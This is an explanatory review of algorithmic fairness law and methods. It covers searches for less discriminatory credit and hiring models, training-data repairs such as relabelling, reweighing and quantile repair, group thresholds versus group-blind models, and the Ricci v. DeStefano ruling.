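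Some firms are relaxing the separation. In one arrangement, a team builds the best model it can and then tests it for disparate impact. Another firm gives its modelers a tool that estimates bias without revealing the underlying data, but limits how often they can use it. With unlimited runs, a modeler could change features one at a time and work out from the estimates which ones reveal race.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

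If a model has a disparate impact, the audit next checks whether another model would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Such a model often exists, because many models can be about equally accurate while making different mistakes.

| | Creditworthy applicants refused, A | Creditworthy applicants refused, B | Approved, A | Approved, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 100 | 60% | 40% | 90% |
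| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |

Both models approve 500 people and make 100 mistakes, but the impact ratio is 0.67 for Model 1 and 1.00 for Model 2. Training that maximises accuracy could produce either, so a lender that stops after finding Model 1 won't know that Model 2 exists.

Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about search for alternative models by removing one feature at a time and retraining. With 20 features, this produces 20 alternatives, though more than a million combinations of those features are possible. This method also works badly when features overlap, because the remaining ones can replace the one the lender removed. Other firms train thousands of models with different settings and choose the one with the least disparity among those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

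A large search can be misleading if the lender tests every candidate model on the same small sample. With 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap between the groups has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If 1,000 models all had the same true gap and independent sampling errors, the model with the best result would appear about 10 points better than it was. The real exaggeration would be smaller because similar models tested on the same people have correlated errors. Testing the chosen model on new applicants removes this exaggeration.

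### Estimating what a large model could achieve

Rejected applicants have a harder task than lenders because, under Title VII, they must prove that an alternative exists. They rarely have the data or computing power to train a model that could match a commercial one, and the developer may refuse to share its data by claiming it is a trade secret. Cen and colleagues propose that claimants train small models and use them to estimate what a large one could achieve.

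The method depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the lowest prediction error that any model can achieve at each level of disparity. If the disputed model has more error than the frontier allows at a smaller disparity, then a less discriminatory alternative exists. To find the frontier, the claimant trains small models with different penalties for disparity, plots each one's error and disparity, and traces the lower edge of the points. The claimant then fits a formula to that edge:

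lowest error = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(disparity)

N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training examples, and h is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. The error is cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. Because N and D appear only in the second and third terms, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

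Suppose the small models have 10,000 parameters and 10,000 training examples, the disputed model has a million of each, and the fitted values are C₂ = 2 and C₃ = C₄ = 0.5. The second and third terms then add 0.040 to the small models' error but only 0.004 to the disputed model's.

| Disparity | Lowest error, small models | Predicted lowest error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.340 | 0.304 |
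| 5 points | 0.370 | 0.334 |

If the disputed model has an error of 0.340 and a disparity of 20 points, none of the small models improves on it. But the formula predicts that a model of the same size could have an error of 0.334 and a disparity of only 5 points.

The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Cen and colleagues calculate that a claimant could fit the formula with as few as seven small models, because the formula has seven constants.

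The experiments used 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each, and 300 models of each size, three for each of 100 penalties. The formula matched the results closely but not perfectly, even though the data broke its assumption that the other features are independent of group. The experiments varied the size of the models but not the amount of data, and they included no real hiring or lending records.

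Seven models would leave almost no spare data to check whether the formula fits. Even with hundreds of models, several sets of constants fitted about equally well, and these could give different predictions for a much larger model. Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because the small models a claimant finds can never be better than the best possible ones. But they also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed points, which could make the predicted alternatives look better than they are.

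The method is also limited because it measures disparity in average predictions, while an impact claim usually concerns disparity in decisions. The two disparities can differ greatly, so a claimant would also have to show that the alternative reduces the disparity at the employer's cut-off. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that courts might not accept their estimates as proof of an alternative, but suggest that a claimant could still use them to persuade a judge to order more access to the model or its data.

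### How hard must a firm search?

The law doesn't specify exactly how hard a firm must search for alternative models, and firms' efforts vary widely. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the engineer's firm trained as many alternatives as its budget allowed, to show that it could not reasonably have done better. A lawyer at another institution said it often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data. Another engineer thought many firms mainly wanted a search that looked credible to regulators.

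Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy a firm should give up. Some lenders reject any alternative model that performs even slightly worse than the original. An outside specialist described modelers who would refuse a model that scored 0.49 on a common performance measure when the original scored 0.50. The lawyer whose institution often skipped the tests did not think lenders had to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity. A former regulator questioned whether profit alone justified refusing any loss of performance.

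The specialist also pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. If lenders tolerate a loss of that size in ordinary business, it is hard to call a smaller loss unacceptable when accepting it would reduce discrimination. The cases aren't identical, because lenders tolerate the decline partly to avoid the cost of retraining, but a lender could at least be required to show what the lost accuracy would cost. Very small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test applicants, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about one percentage point.

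Scholars also disagree about who should search for less discriminatory alternatives. Cen and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Emily Black and others to require firms to make a reasonable search before they use a model, since firms have the data and the computing power. Cen and colleagues think claimants would still need their own search methods, so that they don't have to trust a firm that says it found nothing. They also cite research by Laufer and others showing that finding the *least* discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. It would therefore be unrealistic to require firms to find the best possible model, but this is not an objection to requiring a reasonable search.

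A firm may not use what it finds, even after a thorough search. At many lenders, executives can reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. Some lenders write a memo for regulators that lists any viable alternatives and explains why they didn't adopt them. Such a memo could help a claimant prove the third step of an impact case, but lenders prepare it for inspections that are confidential.

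## How is training data repaired for each form of discrimination?

In data repair, a developer changes the labels, weights or features of the training data, then trains a model in the ordinary way. A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model, by contrast, usually keeps its training data and changes the model. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, report the common argument that data repair is the most flexible intervention, because the developer can train any kind of model on the repaired data.

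The right repair depends on how the discrimination got into the data. If past decisions used the protected attribute openly, deleting its column may be enough. If another feature acts as a proxy for the attribute, the developer has to change the features. If past decision-makers were biased, the developer has to change the labels or their weights. A repair aimed at the wrong cause can leave the disparity as large as before.

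### What deleting the attribute achieves

Suppose a lender trains a model on decisions made under Rule 1, which required a credit score of 600 from group A and 650 from group B. The lender deletes the group column and keeps the score. Rule 1 approved 80 of the 150 applicants who scored between 600 and 649, or 53%, so a model with a 50% cut-off approves everyone in that band. The double standard is gone. (The approval rates are no longer equal, though. They were 60% for both groups, and are now 60% for A and 74% for B.)

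Deleting the group column does not change Rule 2, which never used it. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) measured how often real data resemble one case or the other. They trained decision trees on four data sets, with and without the protected attribute, and compared how often each group received the favourable prediction.

| Data set | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
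|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| US census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
| US communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census occupations | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

Deleting the sensitive attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the other three datasets. Kamiran and Calders also deleted the features most closely correlated with the attribute, one by one. This narrowed the gap further but also reduced accuracy.

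### Repairing one rule at a time

Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, a thesis supervised by Josep Domingo-Ferrer, designed separate repairs for the two forms of discrimination. The method starts by extracting if-then rules from past decisions. A *direct* rule names the group, as in "if the applicant is a foreign worker in New York City, do not hire". A *redlining* rule reaches the group through another feature, as in "if the applicant lives in zip code 10451 in New York City, do not hire". (Again, the word does not imply intent.)

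To test a direct rule, Hajian divides the group's refusal rate by the refusal rate for everyone in the same situation. The rule needs repair if the result reaches a chosen limit, such as 1.2. In the lending example, the lender's staff refused 70% of group B and 55% of all applicants. The result is 1.27, so "if in group B, refuse" needs repair. Hajian offers two ways to do it:

- **Change the group entry.** The lender relists 31 approved members of A as members of B. Group B now has 531 recorded members and still 350 refusals, a rate of 65.9%, which brings the result just below 1.2.
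- **Change the outcome.** The lender turns 34 approvals in A into refusals. The overall refusal rate rises to 58.4%, and the result again falls just below 1.2.

Neither change improves the record of anyone in B. The first misstates which group people belong to, and the second only makes the data less favorable to A.

A third method, *rule generalisation*, is more targeted. An employer might say that it rejected foreign applicants for their low experience, not their origin. Hajian accepts this if nearly all the foreign applicants had low experience and the employer rejected inexperienced applicants in general about as often as foreign ones. If only the first condition holds, the repair changes rejections to hires for foreign applicants who did have experience, until the two rejection rates are close enough to meet the second. If the first condition fails, the method can't be used, so it has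 to be combined with one of the other two.

For a redlining rule, the data may not record who belongs to the group. Hajian then uses outside information, such as census figures, to calculate the lowest refusal rate the group could have had. Under Rule 2, the lender refused every southerner. Suppose the census shows that 80% of southerners belong to B and that 80% of B live in the south.

1. At least 80% + 100% − 100% = 80% of southerners are both in B and refused.
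2. Members of B make up 80% of southerners, so the refusal rate among B's southerners is 80% / 80% = 100%.
3. Since 80% of B live in the south, the refusal rate for B as a whole is at least 80%.

The overall refusal rate is 50%, and 80% / 50% = 1.6, well above the limit of 1.2. The lender can therefore detect the problem without a group column, but it needs one to repair the data. One version of the repair turns approvals into refusals for members of A who live in the north. The lender must change 167 of these approvals to get below the limit. Approvals in A fall from 400 to 233 while B stays at 100, so the impact ratio rises only from 0.25 to 0.43. The repaired data pass Hajian's test, but the impact ratio is still far below the four-fifths threshold.

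Hajian tried these repairs on 32,561 US census records, with women and young people as the protected groups. Changing outcomes removed all 274 direct rules above a limit of 1.2 and all 21 redlining rules above a limit of 1.1, without losing any of the 5,092 common rules in the data or adding new ones. Changing group entries to repair the direct rules lost 4% of the common rules, and deleting the protected attributes lost 66%.

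That last comparison is a weaker criticism than it seems, because deleting the sex column automatically removes every rule that mentions sex. The figures also count rules rather than decisions, so they don't show how a model trained on the repaired data would treat new applicants.

### Relabelling and reweighing

Kamiran and Calders instead aim to make the rate of favourable outcomes in the training data equal across whole groups. Suppose the lender uses its past decisions under Rule 2 as labels, so that 400 of the 500 applicants in A and 100 of the 500 in B are labelled "approved".

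Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call *massaging*, turns some refusals in B into approvals and the same number of approvals in A into refusals. The number of each is

gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.6 × (500 × 500) / 1,000 = 150

Both groups then have 250 approvals, a rate of 50%, and the total number of approvals stays the same. To choose whom to relabel, the developer trains a model on the original data and uses it to score everyone. The refused members of B with the highest scores become approvals, and the approved members of A with the lowest scores become refusals. These are the borderline cases, where changing a label should reduce accuracy the least.

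Reweighing changes no labels but makes some records count for more in training. Each record's weight depends on its combination of group and label. The weight is the share of the data that combination would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. For example, if half of all applicants are in group B and half of all applicants are approved, the expected share for approved members of B is 25%. If their actual share is 10%, each of their records gets a weight of 2.5.

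| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Refused, group A | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Approved, group B | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Refused, group B | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |

Some training methods can't use weights. For these, the developer can duplicate or drop records until each of the four cells has 250. Kamiran and Calders tried choosing the records at random and tried *preferential sampling*, which duplicates and drops the borderline cases first.

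All these methods use group membership during training, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input. Whether using it in training is itself disparate treatment is a separate legal question.

Kamiran and Calders tested the methods on 48,842 US census records, predicting who had a high income. With preferential sampling, the gap between men and women in a decision tree's predictions fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. For a model that copies the label of the most similar past cases, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally balanced accuracy and equality better than reweighing or random sampling. Repairs had more effect on models that respond strongly to small changes in the data, such as decision trees, than on more stable ones.

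### How a proxy can survive the repair

These results depend on which features the model uses. Suppose the lender trains a model on the repaired Rule 2 data with district as its only feature. After relabelling, 350 of the 500 northerners (70%) have the label "approved", compared with 150 of the 500 southerners (30%). With a 50% cut-off, the model reproduces Rule 2 by approving every northerner and refusing every southerner.

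Reweighing fails more completely. It changes no labels, so every northerner in the data is still approved and every southerner is still refused. The weighted data look perfectly fair because each group makes up half of the weighted northerners. But new applicants have no weights, and 80% of A still live in the north, so a model that learns this pattern will still approve 80% of A.

More features help, but not always. In the biased decisions, the lender's staff approved all 300 creditworthy applicants in A but only 150 of the 300 in B. Suppose the model has two features, district and a perfect record of who is creditworthy. Relabelling now changes 75 approvals to rejections and 75 rejections to approvals. The table shows the chance of approval that a flexible model would predict for creditworthy applicants after relabelling.

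| Training data | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 90% | 60% |
| Reweighed | 91% | 70% |
| Relabelled, using scores that take account of group | 75% | 75% |
| Relabelled, using scores that ignore group | 95% | 55% |

Reweighing narrows the difference between districts but doesn't reverse their order. If the lender can afford only 300 loans and approves applicants with the highest predictions first, it gives 240 to A and 60 to B, as it did before the repair.

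Relabelling can solve the problem or make it worse, depending on whether the model that scores the candidates uses the group. If it does, it gives creditworthy members of B the same score wherever they live, so the relabelled records are spread evenly across districts. If it doesn't, it has already learned to score northerners higher. Relabelling then changes B's northerners to approvals and A's southerners to refusals, which strengthens the link between living in the north and getting a loan.

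Equal rates may also be the wrong target. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders criticize earlier methods for trying to remove the whole gap, although other attributes such as education may explain part of it. For the lender that approved the 350 applicants in A and 250 in B whose income would cover the repayments, relabelling would mark 50 people in A who could afford the loan as refused and 50 in B who could not as approved. If the income requirement is justified, the original labels were correct.

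### Quantile repair of features

Feldman and colleagues, who designed the test that predicts group from the other features, also proposed a repair for data that fail it. They leave the labels unchanged and modify the features so that each has the same distribution in every group.

The repair replaces a person's value with the median, across groups, of the values at the same rank. In symbols, a person in group g with value y gets

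repaired value = M(F_g(y))

where F_g(y) is the share of the person's own group at or below y, and M(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u. With two groups, the median is simply the midpoint.

In an invented example from the paper, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

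| | Position in own group | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 standard deviations above the mean | 750 | 625 |
| Man | 2 standard deviations above the mean | 500 | 625 |
| Man | 1 standard deviation above the mean | 450 | 550 |
| Woman | At the mean | 550 | 475 |

The repair keeps the ranking within each group, so an employer can still pick the strongest women and the strongest men, but it changes the ranking between groups. For example, a man who scored 450 now ranks above a woman who scored 550. This is fair if the test understates men's ability, but hard to defend if it measures both groups equally well. Some admissions policies have a similar effect without changing scores. Under a Texas law that Feldman and colleagues mention, the state university admits the top tenth of every high school class, so it compares students only with others at their own school.

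A *partial repair* moves each value only part of the way:

partly repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

A λ of 0 leaves the data unchanged and a λ of 1 gives the full repair. At λ = 0.5, the woman with 750 gets 687.5 and the man with 500 gets 562.5. The man who scored 450 gets 500 and the woman who scored 550 gets 512.5, so she still scores higher than he does. Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that moves people partway through the ranking instead of partway along the score scale. This version can reverse the order of people within a group, but the two performed about equally well in their experiments.

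### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on the three data sets they had used for the prediction test. They measured a model's usefulness as 100% minus its balanced error rate, so random guessing scores 50%. The repair raised the impact ratio from below 0.8 to above 0.8 in all three data sets.

Repair reduced usefulness by very different amounts. On the 48,842 census records, repaired for sex, usefulness fell only from about 74% to 72%. On the 1,000 German borrowers, repaired for age, it fell from about 72% to 50%. The repaired German data satisfied the four-fifths rule, but so does a model that approves people by coin toss. An impact ratio alone therefore can't distinguish a successful repair from one that destroyed the useful information.

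The third data set covered the 118 firefighters whose promotion exam led to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, and it had no independent record of who was good at the job. The researchers treated everyone with a combined score of at least 70% as correctly promoted, so any repair that changed a result counted as a loss.

Repairing the census data for sex and race together reduced usefulness about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs, so the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The size of the data set probably helped, because each combination of sex and race still had plenty of people. At some intermediate settings, the impact ratio went above 1, meaning the model favoured the group it had previously disadvantaged.

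Losses of accuracy in such tests are hard to interpret because the labels may be biased. In the lending example, the staff refused 150 creditworthy people in B, so a model that approved exactly the creditworthy applicants would match only 85% of the staff's decisions, while one that copied the staff would score 100%. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that lower measured accuracy may be the desired result when the old accuracy came from discriminatory decisions. Kamiran and Calders also measured accuracy on unaltered labels, so their loss of about two points may overstate the true loss.

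### Combinations of features

Quantile repair treats each feature separately, so it can miss features that reveal the group only in combination. It would change nothing in the earlier example of two yes-or-no features, because each already has the same distribution in both groups.

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) closes this gap by moving all the features together. *Optimal transport* is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. With two groups of equal size, the developer pairs each member of A with a member of B so that the sum of the squared distances is as small as possible, then moves both members of each pair to their midpoint. For the two yes-or-no features, one solution leaves the first feature unchanged and sets the second to one half for everyone. Nobody can then infer a person's group from either feature or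 from both together.

Unordered categories, such as occupation, are harder to repair because they have no median. Feldman and colleagues removed all such features before their experiments. In the census data, these included each person's relationship to the householder, where "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly. They therefore never tested the repair on the strongest proxy in the data. For the same reason, *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) repaired only age and weekly working hours in the census records.

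### New applicants

A developer only has to reweigh or relabel the training data once. Feature repair has to continue after the model is in use, because a model trained on repaired scores needs new applicants' scores to be repaired too.

First, the calculation covers only the people in the data. A new applicant may have a combination of features that none of them had, and repeating the calculation for each new applicant is slow. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) fits a smooth function through the original movements and uses it to repair new applicants' data. The paper tests this method on simulated data and German credit records. The method assumes that new applicants come from the same population as those in the original data.

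Other researchers start from a small sample in which the group is known. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* learned a repair from such a sample and applied it to a larger archive. Among people with similar education, the repair reduced the dependence of age and working hours on sex about fourfold in the sample and threefold in the archive. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) reports at least a threefold reduction in census records that were not used to learn the repair. These reductions are substantial, but a third of the original dependence may remain for a model to use.

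Second, the repair depends on the applicant's group. A score of 500 becomes 625 for a man but 437.5 for a woman, so the lender has to know whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

 

Many lenders may not ask which group an applicant belongs to. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) offers a repair that doesn't require knowing each person's group, but it handles only one protected attribute with two values.

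### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare the repairs under the same conditions. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) applied four repairs to standard data sets, including one on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The table shows the impact ratio of the labels in the training data, before anyone trains a model.

| Repair | US census | COMPAS | German credit |
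|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Reweighing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantile repair | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Learned representations | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

*Optimised pre-processing* randomly changes both features and labels, within limits on how much any one person's record can change. *Learned representations* replace the features with new numbers designed to hide each person's group. On the German data, the second method labelled all 1,000 borrowers as good risks. This makes the ratio between the groups' rates of good labels a perfect 1, but a model trained on those labels can't learn to tell good risks from bad. On COMPAS, the method cut positive labels from 2,795 to 161.

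Quantile repair changes features but not labels, so the ratio of the labels stays the same however well the repair works. The table that Oldfield and colleagues present therefore can't support their conclusion that quantile repair has little effect by itself. A fair test would train a model on the repaired features and compare its predictions. Reweighing gets a perfect score because the weights are calculated to produce it. Oldfield and colleagues did train a model on the reweighed census data, and found smaller gaps between men and women at most cut-offs, with about the same balanced accuracy.

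*The more the merrier* (2025), a comparison of methods for credit scoring, warns that quantile repair greatly reduces the predictive ability of models trained on the repaired data. This matches the original result for German borrowers, but not the one for the census data.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared data repair with methods that change the training procedure or adjust a finished model's predictions. They used three real data sets and one simulated one, then repeated the tests on synthetic versions made with random noise so that the data reveal little about any real person. Reweighing was the only data repair among the three most reliable methods. It consistently reduced gaps in favourable outcomes, but often made predictions measurably less accurate. The other two methods adjust predictions after training, and they usually balanced smaller gaps against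 accuracy better. Their legal drawback is that they treat applicants differently by group at the moment of decision, much as Rule 1 does.

Developers still have to decide which features need repair. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) presents a framework for finding and weakening proxies in lending. It distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group only in combination.

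*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) presents a repair for data in which some attributes are missing or ambiguous. On one census dataset, models trained on the repaired data were on average 2.2% more useful than those from the best competing method. According to the study, a powerful model might still find traces of the protected attribute in complicated correlations.

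Even a repair that finds every disputed decision may leave a large disparity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested this by reversing every decision that its method flagged as biased. In census data, the impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45 for sex and from 0.39 to 0.58 for race. In COMPAS data, it rose from 0.65 to 0.70. All three ratios stayed below 0.8 because the method treated features such as education and working hours as merit, and these also differ between groups. A developer could repair those features too and bring the ratios closer to 1. Whether that would remove discrimination or discard a legitimate qualification depends on what the job requires, which can't be determined from the data.

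## Can disparate impact be reduced without disparate treatment?

A developer can often reduce disparate impact without disparate treatment by correcting a fault in the model, such as a badly chosen target. If the groups' results still differ after that, equalising them means treating some applicants differently even though they have the same prospects. The most accurate way to do this is to set a separate threshold for each group, as Rule 1 did, but Title VII forbids that for employment tests. Many developers instead try to equalise results with a model that never receives the protected attribute. These models usually rely on proxies for that attribute, and American legal scholars disagree about whether that is lawful.

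### Training with group data and deciding without it

A *disparate learning process* uses the protected attribute during training but yields a model that does not take it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use the term for a family of methods meant to satisfy treatment parity and impact parity together. Relabelling training data is one example. Other methods leave the data alone and change what training tries to minimise:

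prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average predictions)²

A larger λ produces a smaller gap but lower accuracy. The developer needs the group column to calculate the gap during training, but the finished model is *blind*, meaning it makes predictions without the column.

These methods are appealing mainly for legal reasons. If disparate treatment meant only giving a model race as an input, using a race-blind model could not qualify.

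### Why group thresholds are more accurate

Suppose the lender knows every applicant's chance of repaying. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 220 |

If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, approving them is correct with probability p and refusing them with probability 1 − p. Approving instead of refusing therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1, which is +0.2 for someone at 60% and −0.2 for someone at 40%. A lender that cares only about accuracy approves everyone above 50%, which is 300 people in A and 180 in B.

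If the lender wants to approve 240 people in each group, it does best by taking the 240 with the highest chances in each. If it approved someone in B at 40% and refused someone in B at 60%, swapping the two would add 0.4 expected correct decisions and leave both groups' approval rates unchanged. When no such swap remains, the lender has a threshold for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that this holds for any required gap or impact ratio. It also holds if the lender insists that nobody in the disadvantaged group lose an approval.

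A blind lender, which does not see applicants' groups, cannot rank the groups separately. Suppose it knows each applicant's chance of repaying and their district, and that 80% of the people in every row for A live in the north and 80% of those in every row for B live in the south. Its cheapest way to equalise approval rates is to refuse northerners with a 60% chance of repaying and approve southerners with a 40% chance.

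| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 50% | 300 | 180 | 72.0% |
| Group thresholds | 240 | 240 | 69.6% |
| Blind rule using district | 240 | 240 | 68.0% |

The blind rule is less accurate, and it also harms some of the people it is meant to help. Of the 100 northerners it newly refuses, 20 belong to B, and they are refused while southerners in B who are less likely to repay get loans. Group thresholds avoid this because they preserve the ranking within each group.

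These results assume that the lender's estimates are correct, which they may not be if the training labels record biased decisions.

### When the features reveal the group

If district matched group perfectly, the lender could rewrite any rule about group as a rule about district. More generally, suppose the protected attribute z is a function of the other features x, z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) then equals f(x, g(x)), which takes only x as input. A sufficiently flexible blind model can therefore reproduce any rule that uses the attribute, including group thresholds. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be no less legally suspect than the rule it copies.

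Features rarely predict group membership perfectly, but a blind method works better the more accurately they do. This gives developers a perverse incentive to add features that predict group membership and nothing else.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues illustrated these points with a blind method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and others. They first simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and the men had 11 years on average while the women had 5. The women also generally had longer hair. The blind method raised the women's hiring rate to 105% of the men's by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and hired several long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone.

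The second experiment used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only a little better than chance.

An ordinary model trained on these labels admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind method raised this to 77.6%, and group thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy. The difference is small, but 77.6% was the most this blind method could reach, whereas group thresholds could reach almost 100% with a loss of less than one more percentage point of accuracy. Another blind method might have a higher limit. Of the 43 people whom the blind method newly rejected, 5 were women, whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

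Lipton and colleagues then compared the methods on five public data sets. The table shows the impact ratio for each, with the group thresholds set to match the blind method's accuracy.

| Data set | Ordinary model | Blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
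| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The blind method slightly worsened the disparity in two data sets and did as well as group thresholds in one. The credit card comparison makes group thresholds look better than they should, because the blind method's accuracy had dropped from 82% to 74% and the thresholds were allowed to lose as much accuracy.

### Later results

Blind methods rely on proxies for a deeper reason than a flaw in one algorithm. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out the best possible blind prediction when two groups must receive the same distribution of predictions. It depends on the ordinary prediction and on a quantity proportional to

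P(A | features) / P(A) − P(B | features) / P(B)

If district were the lender's only feature, this would be 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 for a northerner and −1.2 for a southerner. The best blind model therefore adjusts its predictions according to an estimate of each person's group. Divol and Gaucher also proved that this model does not always preserve the ranking within a group. The best blind rule can reject an applicant under a lenient standard and accept the same applicant under a stricter one.

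Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found the same behaviour inside neural networks. They trained networks to label photos of celebrities, for example as smiling or attractive, with a penalty for unequal results between groups. They then tried to predict each person's group from the networks' internal calculations. In 71 of 72 pairings of a label with a protected attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the group easier to predict.

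To see whether this affected decisions, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, one for the label and one for the person's sex, and added them together with adjustable weights. The sum matched a penalised network's decisions about as well as a copy of that network retrained from a new random start. They then replaced each person's sex output with a typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they only retrained the network. In a test with relabelled training data, up to 35% changed. Few decisions changed where the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly. Sex is easier to tell from photos than from most loan applications, so these figures are probably near the high end.

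Group thresholds have performed well in larger comparisons. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six data sets, using methods that repaired the data, changed the training or did neither. Applying group thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative. They aimed for equal error rates, not equal approval rates, and used only tabular data. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) identifies another drawback of withholding the protected attribute from a model. A developer who must also add random noise to protect people's privacy may then need more of it.

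### Reductions that avoid the trade-off

All these results assume a fixed target and fixed features, but a developer can often change both. For example, changing the hospital program's target from cost to illness reduced the racial disparity without using race. The proof about group thresholds also compares rules that are already as accurate as possible. Most real models are less accurate than they could be, so a lender can sometimes find another model with the same accuracy and a smaller disparity.

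Lipton later warned against treating equal rates as the goal. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) describe a judge who achieves perfect parity by denying parole to everyone, which wrongs every prisoner who deserved release. They make a similar objection to race-blindness, since a rule that suits a just society may block remedies in an unjust one. They recommend finding out what causes a disparity and who can correct it. For example, if group B has low scores because its credit records contain little information, collecting better records addresses the cause, while lowering the group's threshold only offsets the result.

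### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The leading American case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. Of the candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were therefore 0.54 and 0.34. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight vacant jobs, and all ten were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

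The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that rejecting the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defense. An employer can justify a race-conscious action as a way to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

New Haven's statistics were enough only for the first step of an impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The record suggested that the exams were job-related, since the consultants who wrote them had interviewed officers and ridden with them on duty to learn what the jobs required. The city suggested that weighting the written and oral exams differently would have helped Black candidates, but it had no evidence that the new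 weighting would be equally valid. The Court concluded that fear of a lawsuit did not justify the city's decision. It left open whether the city had also violated the Constitution.

### Designing a model or deciding a case

*Ricci* concerned exam results that already existed. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that a developer who considers race while building a model is often in a different position from the employer in that case. Employers may lawfully recruit in places that attract more Black applicants, even though the extra competition reduces other applicants' chances. Kim thinks many choices in model-building are similar, because they remove an unfair obstacle for everyone and no applicant had a right to the earlier model.

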